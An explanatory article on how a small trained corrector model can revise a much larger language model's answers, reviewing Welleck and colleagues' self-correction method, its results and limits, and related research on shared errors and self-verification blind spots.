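# Why a small corrector can improve a much larger language model, and when it stops helping

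## What a corrector is, and the first result with a small one

A corrector is a language model that reads a task and another model's finished answer, then writes a revised answer to replace it. The other model is called the generator, and its original answer is called the draft. Since 2022, researchers have reported that a corrector can improve the answers of a much larger generator. This is useful because owners of large models often don't let anyone else alter them, and altering them is expensive even for the owners, while a small model is cheap to train and run.

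A model's size is its number of parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The best-known early experiment paired a corrector of 1.3 billion parameters with a generator of roughly 175 billion, about 135 times as many.

Two common ways to fit a model to a task are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the input before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. In the experiments below, the small model was fine-tuned on the arithmetic tasks and the very large one was only prompted, which affects how to interpret the results.

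### Two models in sequence

The claim goes back to a preprint from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, start from a complaint about ordinary text generation: it happens in a single pass. If the output is slightly wrong, the only remedy is to start again, which throws away whatever the first attempt got right. And first attempts often get a lot right. A sentence may contain three of the five words it had to contain, or a solution to a word problem may follow the correct plan and miss one step. They therefore split the work into two stages:

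p(y|x) = Σ p₀(y₀|x) · pθ(y|y₀, x), summed over all possible drafts y₀

Here x is the task, y₀ the draft and y the final answer. The first factor, p₀(y₀|x), is the probability that the generator writes draft y₀ given task x. The second, pθ(y|y₀, x), is the probability that the corrector writes y given the task and that draft. The subscript θ stands for the corrector's parameters, the only ones that this training changes. The sum covers all possible drafts because many different drafts can lead to the same final answer. There are too many to compute the sum, so in practice the generator writes one draft and the corrector revises it once. The corrector can also revise its own output, either for a fixed number of rounds or, if a score is available at that point, until the answer reaches a target score.

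The corrector receives x as well as y₀, so a model that ignored the draft and solved the task from scratch would also fit the formula. Separate tests are therefore needed to find out which of the two models is responsible for a gain.

The method's name causes some confusion because "self-correction" suggests one model reviewing its own work, and many later papers use the word that way. Here the "self" is the whole system. On a poster, Welleck and colleagues define a self-corrector as a generator plus a learned corrector. In their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues classify the method as cross-model correction, in which one model corrects an answer written by another. They add that this design cannot show whether a language model can improve its own best answer. Evidence about whether models can fix their own mistakes therefore does not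 carry over to a small trained corrector, or vice versa.

### How the corrector learns

Training a corrector by example requires pairs of bad drafts and good corrections, which don't exist for most tasks. Welleck and colleagues build these pairs from the generator's own samples. This requires only a value function v(y), which gives any output a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. For arithmetic programs, the value is 1 if the program runs and produces the right answer, and 0 otherwise. For sentences that must contain certain keywords, it is the share of those keywords present. For toxicity, it comes from Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, and is higher for less toxic text.

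The loop then runs as follows.

1. For each training task the generator writes several outputs. Each goes into a pool along with its value.
2. Within each task, any two outputs with different values form a pair. The worse one plays the part of the draft and the better one becomes the target.
3. The training procedure draws pairs from this collection at random, with a preference for large improvements and for targets that resemble the draft.
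4. The corrector trains on the drawn pairs. It reads the task and the worse output, and gradient descent adjusts its weights so that the better output becomes more probable (the loss is −log pθ(y′|y, x)).
5. The corrector rewrites outputs from the pool. Its revisions, with their values, join the pool, and the loop goes back to pairing.

The preference in the third step has an exact form. For a task x, the probability of drawing the pair with draft y and target y′ is

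P[(x, y, y′)|x] ∝ exp( α·(v(y′) − v(y)) + β·s(y, y′) ) / Z(y)

The first term in the exponent measures how much better the target is than the draft, and the second measures how similar the two texts are. The experimenter chooses the constants α and β, which set how much each term counts. Z(y) is the sum of the same exponential over all the targets available for draft y, so that a draft with fifty possible targets gets no more weight than a draft with two. The conference version by Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2023), published under the same title, specifies an off-the-shelf sentence model for s. This model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is calculated from their lists.

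With invented numbers, suppose β is 5 and a wrong program has two right programs as possible targets, one with similarity 0.9 and one with 0.5. Both improve the value by the same amount, so the first is e^(5 × 0.4) ≈ 7.4 times as likely to come up in training. The corrector therefore trains mostly on small repairs and only occasionally on complete rewrites.

The formula simplifies further in the arithmetic tasks, where the value is always 0 or 1. Every pair improves the value by exactly 1, so the factor e^α appears in every term and dividing by Z(y) cancels it. Once the pairs are formed, the choice of which correct program to use as the target therefore depends only on similarity. With keyword coverage or toxicity, outputs can be partly good, so both improvement and similarity affect the choice.

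The fifth step, which Welleck and colleagues call exploration, addresses a gap in the first two. If the generator gets a training problem wrong in every sample, the pool has no right output for that problem, so the corrector can't learn from it. A partly trained corrector may find a right answer, and the problem then contributes pairs.

In the arithmetic set-up, the corrector starts as a copy of a generator that Welleck and colleagues had already fine-tuned to write such programs. So even before it was trained as a corrector, it could solve some of the problems without a draft.

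### A worked example

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems, which these experiments turn into requests for a short Python program that computes the answer. In one of them, Jennifer needs 20 minutes to groom each of her two dogs and grooms both every day; the question is how many hours this takes her in 30 days. The generator's draft is

```
a=20*2
b=a*30
answer=b
print(answer)
```

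It prints 1200, which is the right number of minutes. The corrector's version is

```
a=20*2
b=a*30
c=b/60
answer=c
print(answer)
```

and this prints 20. The corrector inserted one line, changed another to match, and left the remaining three as they were. To do this it had to notice that the question asks for hours, which it could only get from the task. It did not have to work out that one multiplies minutes by dogs and then by days, since the draft contained that already.

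Welleck and colleagues print other, similar corrections. One draft multiplies both weekday and weekend television hours by seven, and the corrector changes the multipliers to five and two. Another draft leaves out a 20% discount, and the corrector appends two lines to subtract it. In a problem about a girl called Julia, she has $40, spends half of it on a game and spends a quarter of the rest on purchases inside the game. The draft reaches the right remainder, 15, on its fourth line, then adds 40 and prints 55. Welleck and colleagues present the fix as a more sophisticated correction in several parts and count the draft's second line as an error too, but that line's arithmetic is correct, and deleting the final addition would have been enough. All the printed examples are successes, so they show what a repair can look like but not how often one happens.

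### Results when both models are the same size

Welleck and colleagues first tested the method with a generator and a corrector of equal size, on three kinds of task, before trying large generators. For arithmetic, both were GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on text and code. The arithmetic experiments, from easiest to hardest, were MultiArith, a single set of simple word problems; Multitask, which mixes problems from four such sets; and GSM, which uses the GSM8K dataset.

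Two rates describe what a corrector does to a set of drafts. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong drafts that it turns into right answers, and the damage rate, d, is the share of right drafts that it turns into wrong ones. If the generator is right on a fraction a of the problems, then correcting every draft gives a score of

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

A gate is a rule or a model that decides which drafts go to the corrector and which stay as they are. An oracle gate looks up the true answer and sends only the wrong drafts. It brings the score to a + (1 − a)r, with the damage gone. It is also unavailable in real use, because anyone who knows the true answer has no need of either model. Welleck and colleagues report the arithmetic results both ways, with one correction per draft:

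| Test | Generator alone (% right) | Every draft corrected | Oracle gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00 | 98.33 | 99.17 |
| Multitask | 49.02 | 73.53 | 78.24 |
| GSM | 8.57 | 21.26 | 24.22 |

The middle column shows the scores a user could obtain, and the gains in it are large. The gap between the middle and last columns is damage done by the corrector, and a later section works out the rate. On GSM, Welleck and colleagues compare the pair with a single fine-tuned GPT-Neo of 2.7 billion parameters, slightly more than the two small models have together. The single model scored 18.80, about two and a half points below the pair, so adding a second stage worked better here than putting a similar number of parameters into one model.

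For keyword-constrained sentences, the models were versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The corrector made up to three passes, stopping once every required word was present. This stopping rule is also a gate, but a legitimate one, because the keywords are part of the task and anyone can check for them. On CommonGen, which asks for a sensible sentence using a few given words, coverage of those words rose from 91.38% to 94.58%. On E2E, which asks for prose based on a list of facts about a restaurant, coverage rose from 91.50% to 98.77%.

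NeuroLogic, a decoding method that pushes the generator towards the required words while it writes, reaches 97.70% on CommonGen without a corrector. Adding the corrector raised the score to 97.80%. NeuroLogic alone takes about 2 seconds per sentence, though, compared with 0.8 for the generator and corrector without it. On E2E, the corrector beat both NeuroLogic and a slower, more elaborate variant of it. Human judges rated fluency on E2E at 2.98 out of 3, up from 2.94 before correction. The automatic measures on that task were more mixed than the main text suggests, because ROUGE-L and METEOR, which compare the output with reference texts, fell slightly.

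The toxicity experiment used sentence openings that tend to elicit offensive continuations from a language model. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test openings, and a second GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned as a corrector, revised them up to three times. The probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.026, and the average toxicity of the most toxic one fell from 0.527 to 0.171. The best competing method, which retrains the generator with toxicity as a penalty, reached 0.035 and 0.196. Fluency barely declined, and the wording became slightly less varied.

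The toxicity result has two weaknesses. Perspective API supplied both the value function in training and the final score, so the corrector was trained to improve the same score later used to evaluate it, as were the strongest competitors. Also, none of the metrics measures whether the revision keeps the draft's meaning. In the one example that Welleck and colleagues print, the draft has a speaker calling an administration a "bunch of idiots", and the revision has the speaker dismissing its support for a trade agreement. Replacing the sentence with one on a new subject may be acceptable when continuing an open-ended prompt, but it would be a failure in a system that has to keep the generator's content, and these metrics would not detect it.

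### Which parts of the training matter

Welleck and colleagues also removed parts of the training loop one at a time. Without the rule that a target must be better than its draft, the Multitask score fell from 78.24 to 62.35, and CommonGen coverage fell from 94.55% to 91.76%, barely above the generator's 91.38%. Without exploration, the corrector learned only from the generator's samples, and scores fell from 99.17 to 89.20 on MultiArith, from 78.24 to 73.49 on Multitask, and from 23.96 to 17.60 on GSM.

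The sampling formula contributes much less. When pairs were sampled with equal probability, Multitask dropped by one point, to 77.25, and CommonGen coverage also dropped by about one point. The Multitask test set appears to have 510 problems, since most of the reported percentages fit that size, so its one-point drop would be about five problems. The tables have no error bars. Because the improvement term cancels in arithmetic, this comparison in effect tests the preference for similar targets. It is weak evidence that the preference helps, and it doesn't show whether a corrector trained this way makes smaller edits or does less damage, since neither was measured.

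The full method's scores on MultiArith and Multitask in these comparisons, 99.17 and 78.24, are the same as those in the oracle-gate column above, so the arithmetic ablations evidently used the oracle gate, although the tables are not labeled that way. These ablations therefore show which parts of the training help a corrector repair wrong drafts, but not which parts help it leave correct drafts alone.

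A further experiment gave the corrector a written hint about each draft, such as a note that some quantity was missing. On Multitask, with five rounds of correction, the hints raised the score for correcting every draft from 74.31 to 81.76. But the hints came from GPT-3, which was given the true solution. Welleck and colleagues warn that the solution could leak through the hints, and they treat the result only as a sign that hints are feasible. The leak was probably in the hint for a right program, which was the single word "Correct" and so amounted to an instruction to change nothing. The hints seem to have served the same purpose as the oracle gate, which added 5.49 points in this experiment without hints but only 0.59 with them.

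### A small corrector on GPT-3

The evidence that a small corrector can improve a much larger generator came from applying the same small correctors to drafts from much larger models. For arithmetic, these were two versions of GPT-3, both given few-shot prompts. One was the original (the engine "davinci"), and the other was GPT-3 Instruct ("text-davinci-002"), a later version trained to follow instructions. An outside estimate puts the original at 175 billion parameters, and Welleck and colleagues had no further details about either model. In most rows of the results, the corrector had trained only on drafts from a small generator and was first used with the large one in the test.

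| Task | Corrector trained on drafts from | Generator in the test | Generator alone | With corrector | Drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask, % right | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-3 | 46.70 | 80.00 | wrong ones only |
| Multitask, % right | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90 | 90.90 | wrong ones only |
| Multitask, % right | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90 | 92.75 | wrong ones only |
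| GSM, % right | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-3 | 6.96 | 24.30 | wrong ones only |
| GSM, % right | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80 | 45.00 | wrong ones only |
| GSM, % right | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80 | 45.92 | wrong ones only |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | 0.383 | 0.027 | all |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | GPT-2 Large | GPT-3 | 0.182 | 0.025 | all |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | GPT-2 Large | GPT-3 Instruct | 0.275 | 0.023 | all |

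The corrector is GPT-Neo 1.3B in all six arithmetic rows and GPT-2 Large in the toxicity rows. Welleck and colleagues do not label the toxicity measure in this table, but its values are consistent with the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

The last column matters most, because every arithmetic row depends on the oracle gate. The gated score is a + (1 − a)r, which cannot fall below a however bad the corrector is. A corrector that replied to everything with a random number would show a gain of zero or slightly more, and ruining half of all right answers would not lower the score. So these rows show that a model of 1.3 billion parameters can repair some of GPT-3 Instruct's errors, but not that a user who put the corrector behind GPT-3 Instruct would get more right answers. On Multitask, GPT-3 Instruct was right 84.90% of the time, so there are far more right drafts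 to spoil than wrong ones to repair, and counting the spoiled drafts could easily turn the gain into a loss.

The largest gains, such as GPT-3's rise from 46.70 to 80.00, came from correcting a model that was larger than the fine-tuned GPT-Neo generator but worse at these tasks. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 49.02 on Multitask and 8.57 on GSM, and GPT-3 with its prompt scored lower on both. The corrector works on a better model's drafts only in the GPT-3 Instruct rows, where the gains are 6 to 9 points. The share of wrong drafts repaired also falls in those rows, a pattern that appears again later.

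Kamoi and colleagues object to this imbalance. Their survey lists Welleck and colleagues' work among the studies that give the correcting model stronger fine-tuning than the generating model. They argue that such a comparison can show that the final answers are better than those of other methods, but not that correction improves on the best first answer the same resources could have produced. The objection is reasonable, though it matters less to someone who has only paid access to a closed model and could not have fine-tuned it anyway. The survey also classes any use of true answers during correction as unrealistic, and criticizes RCI Prompting and Reflexion by name for this. The same criticism applies equally to the arithmetic rows above.

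Training the corrector on the large generator's own drafts raised scores only a little, from 90.90 to 92.75 on Multitask and from 45.00 to 45.92 on GSM. A corrector that had never seen those drafts did nearly as well, which is useful because sampling thousands of drafts from a large model costs money. Both sides of the comparison use the oracle gate, so the scores show that the ability to repair transferred, but whether the retrained corrector did less damage is unknown.

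The toxicity rows are stronger evidence, since the corrector rewrote every output and had no access to a true answer. GPT-3's toxicity score fell from 0.182 to 0.025. With the same corrector, three different large models all finished between 0.023 and 0.027, and GPT-2 Large finished at 0.026. This suggests that the corrector mostly determines the final score, regardless of which model wrote the text. The earlier reservations about the scorer and about meaning also apply here.

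### The published version, and a later run without the gate

The version of the paper published in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, still lacks the arithmetic results missing from the preprint. The figures in the large-generator table are unchanged, and the note that only wrong outputs were corrected is still there. The Multitask rows moved to an appendix, which leaves GSM as the arithmetic test in the main table. Other changes are small. Exploration now comes at the end of each training round instead of the start, and Welleck and colleagues now point out that the strongest toxicity competitors use two or three copies of the model, at least as many as the generator and corrector together.

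Far stronger systems have long since replaced GPT-2, GPT-Neo and both versions of GPT-3. A generator that fails 63% of grade-school word problems leaves a corrector more errors to fix than a current generator does. The training recipe has lasted, and so has the question of what it does when no correct answer is available.

One later experiment bears on that question, though with small generators. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) treat the 2022 method as the case of a more general algorithm where the generator stays frozen, only strict improvements count as training pairs, and each round of training continues from the last. Their version filters pairs by value and doesn't favour targets similar to the draft. They ran it on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with no access to the true answer during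 the test. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to 37.4% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, but stayed at 21.2% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which is close in size to GPT-Neo. Both corrected figures are the best over ten rounds of training as measured on the test questions themselves, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance, and even Qwen's best round brought no gain. The corrector started from the same model as the generator, and the task was to recall facts, where a wrong draft may hold little that a correction can build on.

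## Which errors a small model can fix, and why

On GSM, the fine-tuned GPT-Neo model solved about one problem in twelve by itself, but the corrector built from it fixed about one in eight of the drafts that GPT-3 Instruct got wrong (accuracy rose by 8.2 points out of a possible 63.2). The corrector had trained on more arithmetic by the time of the test, which may explain some of the difference. Six other explanations may account for the rest, and they apply to different kinds of error.

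### The draft does part of the work

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, with the symbol H. If X is the task, Y₀ the draft and Y the right answer, then H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the task, and H(Y|X, Y₀) is what remains after reading the draft as well. A standard theorem relates the two:

H(Y|X, Y₀) ≤ H(Y|X)

More information can't make an ideal predictor more uncertain on average, because the predictor can ignore whatever doesn't help. This theorem doesn't guarantee that a small corrector will do at least as well with a draft as without one, because it assumes a predictor with unlimited computing time and exact knowledge of how tasks, drafts and answers are related. A draft wouldn't help such a predictor at all. The generator produces the draft from the task and random choices unrelated to the right answer, so the draft contains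 no information about the answer beyond what the task already provides. A small trained model is far from ideal, so a draft may help it a great deal or mislead it badly.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal predictor with a limited set of predictors, V. This could be every model that one can get by adjusting the weights of a network of a given size. Their version of entropy is

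H_V(Y|X) = inf (over f in V) of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the right answer y after reading x, E is the average over examples, and "inf" takes the lowest value that any predictor in V can approach. The information in X that these predictors can use is the amount this quantity drops when they can read X. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in the classical sense holds all the information in the plain text, although a language model can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes all of that information usable without adding any.

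A draft can do something similar for a corrector. In the dog-grooming problem, the draft had turned a short story into 20 × 2 × 30, so a model that can't reliably make that translation can start from the result. *Data Checklist* (2024) states the general rule that any feature a program computes from its input creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses the same gap in the classical theory by proposing a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

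Xu and colleagues' theory requires "optional ignorance", which means that V must include predictors that ignore the extra input. If V also includes models that use the task but ignore the draft, the best model in V is guaranteed to do no worse with a draft than without one. But training may not find that model. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of estimates from a finite number of examples, and this limit grows with the complexity of V, so a flexible network trained on few examples can fit them closely and still do badly on new ones. The guarantee also depends on the drafts in use resembling those in training, a condition Welleck and colleagues gave up when they replaced GPT-Neo's drafts with GPT-3's. Xu and colleagues did not study drafts, so how much usable information a draft gives a small corrector still has to be determined by experiment.

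### Most of a near-miss can stay as it is

Suppose a problem takes five steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All five steps are right in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of drafts, and exactly one is wrong in 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%. A small model that gets each step right with probability 0.6 solves 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the problems alone. Suppose that, as a corrector, it repairs 40% of the drafts with a single error, repairs none with more errors, and damages no correct draft.

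| Wrong steps in the draft | Share of drafts | Right after correction, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| One | 33% | 13% |
| Two or more | 8% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 72% |

In the example, the corrector raises the score from 59% to 72%, even though it fails on 92% of the problems when it works alone. To repair a draft with one wrong step, it has to find that step and redo it, and it can copy the other four. If it redoes a step correctly 60% of the time, it must find the wrong step in two cases out of three to repair 40% of these drafts. The example doesn't show whether a model that gets four steps in ten wrong could find the error that often. The result also rests on the assumption that the corrector spoils no correct drafts. Spoiling more than 22% of them would cancel the whole gain.

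The format of the answer also affects how much the corrector has to change. If the answer is a program, the corrector can fix one line and the computer will recalculate every later value that depends on it. In a prose solution, the corrector would have to redo those values itself. Welleck and colleagues used programs in their arithmetic tests, which probably made small repairs easier.

In one example from Welleck and colleagues, Mrs. Wilsborough has saved $500 and buys two tickets at $100 each and three at $50 each, and the question is how much she has left. The draft works out the cost of each kind of ticket and adds them, which gives what she spent. The corrector changes only the line c=a+b, to c=500-a-b. Welleck and colleagues also describe repairs to wrong values, the order of operations and units, which all fit this explanation. However, they don't count how many of the repaired drafts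 had only one thing wrong, so the size of the effect is unknown.

On longer tasks, a smaller share of wrong drafts have only one error. If a draft has five steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, 80% of wrong drafts have exactly one error. With twenty steps at the same accuracy, only 12% of drafts are fully right and 27% have exactly one error, which is 31% of the wrong ones. A corrector that can handle one mistake at a time can therefore fix a much smaller share of the wrong drafts, even though the generator is just as accurate at each step.

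### The corrector trains on something the generator didn't

A generator may fail to meet a requirement because nobody trained it to. Training on web text trains a model to predict what people wrote, including offensive remarks, but not to include a list of required keywords. Greater general ability doesn't necessarily help. GPT-3 Instruct was much better at arithmetic than the original GPT-3, but its toxicity score was worse.

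A corrector for toxicity or keyword coverage needs only a narrow skill, and it is trained for that skill. The toxicity results support this explanation, since retraining the generator against toxicity worked nearly as well as adding a corrector. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against toxicity, and it made little difference which model was trained. Someone who can train the generator for the same requirement has less need for a corrector.

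Welleck and colleagues also gave their correctors hints on these two tasks. Unlike the hints in the arithmetic experiment, these didn't draw on the true answer. For keywords, the hint listed the words still missing, which a few lines of ordinary code can find. Coverage on CommonGen rose from 94.58% to 95.88%. For toxicity, the hint was the feature of the draft that the scoring service rated worst, such as profanity. The toxicity score fell from 0.026 to 0.020, though the system had to call the service for every correction.

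This explanation covers requirements that someone can check without knowing the right answer, such as required terms, length, format, tone, or a publisher's house style. These are the safest uses for a small corrector, because checking a draft against the requirement can show whether it needs correcting. The explanation doesn't extend to arithmetic, where the corrector and a well-trained generator are both meant to produce the right answer.

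### Two models that make different mistakes

A model that is right on 30% of questions may still correctly answer some that a generator with 60% accuracy gets wrong. How many depends on how often the two fail on the same questions. If their mistakes were independent, the weaker model would be right on 30% of the generator's failures, which is 12% of all questions. Correlated errors, mistakes that two models share more often than chance would give, lower that figure, and it falls to zero if the weaker model fails wherever the generator does.

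Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two large collections of test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. On one set of such questions, real models agreed substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes, and more accurate models also shared more errors. One pair of related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong.

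*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, for 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models was right. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A corrector faces a similar difficulty because, when it is right and the generator is wrong, it must overrule a draft that most other models would also have written.

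Research on checking answers gives the best evidence that differences between models help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models each solve problems from nine sets of tasks and judge solutions as correct or incorrect. They measured the benefit of a judge as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the solver's own accuracy. Solvers gained most from a judge in a different model family (such as Qwen3 for a Llama solver), less from another model in their own family, and least from judging their own solutions. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Strong solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in their own family.

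This is a reason to choose a corrector from a different family than the generator. But Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models are better at judging solutions from other families, and a small corrector is usually weak. Their averages combine solvers of many sizes, so they don't show which effect is larger when a small model judges a much larger one. Their judges only accepted or rejected solutions, whereas a corrector has to write a better one.

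### A separate reader

People often miss mistakes in their own writing but spot them in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't have the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. To separate these causes, Tsui put the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. Everything else was identical. A model that fixed the error only in the user's message had the knowledge but didn't use it on its own reply.

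The measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that where the error appeared made no difference, and 100% means the model fixed it only when it seemed to come from the user. The errors came from three sets: 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, 1,313 grade-school problems with solutions in which another model had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had actually made. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering.

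Tsui's further results weaken the case for a separate corrector, which avoids this blind spot because it always receives the draft as someone else's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without a second model. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B (in the mode without long reasoning) from 11.7% to 86.8%. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, had a small blind spot or none. Tsui traces the problem to training data, because the usual collections of example answers contain almost no cases where the writer makes a mistake and then fixes it.

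The 64.5% figure also applies to errors that Tsui chose and inserted. When a model was shown its own uncorrected mistakes as if the user had written them, it fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui calls this a lower bound on the errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. The effect is still much smaller, and it is the relevant one for a corrector, which works on real drafts.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why hiding the source of an error helps so little. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Even after Jin and colleagues adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing each error is, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. The models had no labels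 to go by, so the cause must lie in the answers themselves. The weakness that led a model to make an error also makes the error look right to it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) has a model review its work in a new session, where the text arrives as outside input, in the hope of removing this blind spot. That paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly, and Jin and colleagues' result suggests that a new session alone would leave much of the problem in place.

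*VeriHarness* (2026) lists some other advantages that a checker can have even when it shares the generator's weights. It can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up a source, or follow a list of checks based on earlier failures. A small corrector can do these things too. But neither Tsui nor Jin and colleagues tested a small corrector on a large model's drafts, and a separate corrector still can't fix a mistake that it lacks the knowledge to recognize.

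### Learning to refine

It may also be easier to learn to improve an answer than to produce one. The most direct test so far comes from image generation. In *Correction Training for Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with models that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, a network called the denoiser predicts the finished picture, and the system moves a little way towards that prediction. Ahn and colleagues added a corrector that learns to bring the denoiser's prediction closer to the true picture. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower values are better.

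Adding a corrector to a denoiser adds both layers and training, and either could explain a gain. To test both possibilities, Ahn and colleagues attached a 28-layer corrector to a pretrained 28-layer denoiser and used it once per step. For comparison, they gave the original denoiser the same additional 50,000 training updates and built two 56-layer denoisers, one with randomly initialized new layers and one with copies of the old ones. The corrector improved FID much faster than any of these. With a good first prediction already available, the extra depth and training were better used to learn how to refine it.

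Training everything from scratch almost eliminated the advantage. A 14-layer denoiser with a 14-layer corrector scored 8.74, while a single 28-layer denoiser scored 8.93. The gain returned when the system applied the same corrector three times at each step and took half as many steps to keep the total computation equal, which lowered the score to 5.66.

A denoiser and corrector with 346 million parameters in total also outperformed a single denoiser with 675 million. The smaller denoiser and its corrector had seven layers each, and the corrector ran three times per step. Both systems used 240 steps and the same amount of computation. The pair reached an FID of 4.21, against 4.88 for the larger model. This doesn't show that a small corrector can improve a large generator's output, because the pair ran separately from the larger model and the corrector was as big as its own denoiser. In the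 main experiments, too, the correctors were full-size copies of the denoisers they corrected.

It is an inference that any of this carries over to text, and Ahn and colleagues report a result that calls for caution. After three or more corrections in a row, the predictions looked sharper and more coherent but were on average further from the true picture than the denoiser's first attempt. In some, strawberry seeds lined up in a regular grid. FID measures how real images look as a group, so this does little harm to the score, but the equivalent in a word problem would be a more convincing wrong answer.

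Ahn and colleagues also trained a copy of the denoiser to imitate the corrected predictions without using a corrector. Its FID was 2.04, close to the 1.92 of the full pair and far below the 8.62 of the original. The original network was therefore large enough to make the better predictions once it had examples to learn from. If the same is true of text, a corrector's success would not show that its generator is too weak for the task, and the generator's owner could train most of the gain into the generator itself. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a loosely similar effect inside language models, but only in that one layer partly reverses the layer before it.

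### Errors out of reach

These explanations all require something the corrector can use, either in the draft or in its own training, and it usually has neither when the error comes from missing knowledge. If the draft gives the wrong year for a treaty, the answer has only one step, and the draft contains nothing correct to copy and no sign that the year is wrong. A model with a hundredth of the parameters will usually know fewer facts than the generator, so it has little chance of knowing the right year. This fits the Natural Questions experiment, where ten rounds of training brought Qwen-2.5-1.5B no gain. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that checking helps most on mathematical and logical tasks. A small model can fix such errors if it has access to a reliable source, because it then only needs to look up the fact and copy it correctly.

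Copying from the draft doesn't help the corrector when the overall plan is wrong. In the five-step example, a draft based on a misreading of the question may contain five correct calculations that don't help answer it. The corrector must then solve the problem from the beginning, which it does correctly 8% of the time. Several separate mistakes are nearly as bad. If the corrector repairs one error with probability 0.4, it repairs two independent errors with probability 0.16. Only about 7% of drafts have exactly two errors, so these repairs would add about one point to the 72%. Ahn and colleagues saw a related effect in images. Corrections during the early generation steps changed the structure of a picture, while corrections only in the later steps kept the original pose and refined it. A text corrector acts even later, because it receives the draft after it is complete.

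The corrector has the chance to fix other errors but doesn't recognise them. For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Jin and colleagues point out that a question about a medical image often has no such shortcut. To check whether a finding is on the left or the right, a model has to read the image again, which is the step it got wrong the first time. The models in their study accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After five rounds of using the verdicts as feedback, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up right, depending on the dataset.

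More specific questions helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differed, they turned the difference into a narrow question about the image, which a new session answered without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The method works only when the two answers differ, and when models retried questions they had got wrong, 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it.

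## Choosing whether the small model rewrites, selects or advises

A small model that can't write the right answer may still be able to identify it among several, or detect what is wrong with a draft. It therefore has two uses besides rewriting. As a verifier, it accepts or rejects the generator's answers. As a critic, it writes feedback on the draft, which the generator uses to write a new answer.

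A corrector that rewrites can copy from the draft, but it has to get the changed parts right itself, so its writing ability limits the result. In Welleck and colleagues' toxicity experiment, one corrector brought three large generators to almost the same score. On a task where the generator writes better than the corrector, pulling its answers towards the corrector's level would make them worse.

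A verifier selects one of the generator's answers without changing it, so it can't do better than the best candidate. If each of N attempts is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, that is 89%. Real attempts at the same problem tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true chance is usually lower, and it is zero for a problem the generator always gets wrong.

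The verifier's own errors can matter long before the pool runs out. Suppose it accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the system uses the first answer it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

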